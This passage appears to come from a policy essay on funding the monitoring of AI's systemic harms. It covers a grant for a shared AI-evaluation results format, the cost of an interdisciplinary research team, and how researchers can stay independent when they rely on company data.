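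Some funders of work on advanced AI also support shared tools. Founders Pledge, a charitable funder, gave $63,000 to the EvalEval Coalition, a 400-member group that created a common format for test results. The US government's AI testing centre has adopted the format, and the grant pays for a public dashboard where researchers and policymakers can compare results. This helps in a small but practical way with the first of Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's bridging problems, since researchers can more easily judge what a test establishes if they can compare it with other tests.

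### What would it cost?

At an assumed average of $200,000 each per year, including overheads, a team of ten economists, sociologists, data engineers and lawyers would cost $2 million a year, or $10 million over five years. That is well beyond a British seed grant, but one year's cost is only 0.2% of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety in 2026. Finding people who understand both AI and labour markets, and who would turn down a company salary, might be harder than finding the money.

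Researchers also find it harder to stay independent when they rely on companies for data. Kasirzadeh lists an affiliation with Google DeepMind on the bridging paper, and the evidence on automation and jobs depends partly on Anthropic's data. Both facts are reasons for other teams to repeat the research, though neither makes it wrong. Contracts should let researchers publish without the company's approval. Governments could also require companies to provide data, as the European Union already does when approved researchers request it from the largest online platforms.

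Funders could monitor systemic harms without taking much time from urgent technical work by hiring economists and asking safety researchers only for records they already keep and a few days' help interpreting them. Some of this monitoring would also help prevent catastrophe, because records of how people use AI agents could reveal an attempted cyberattack as well as the automation of junior jobs.
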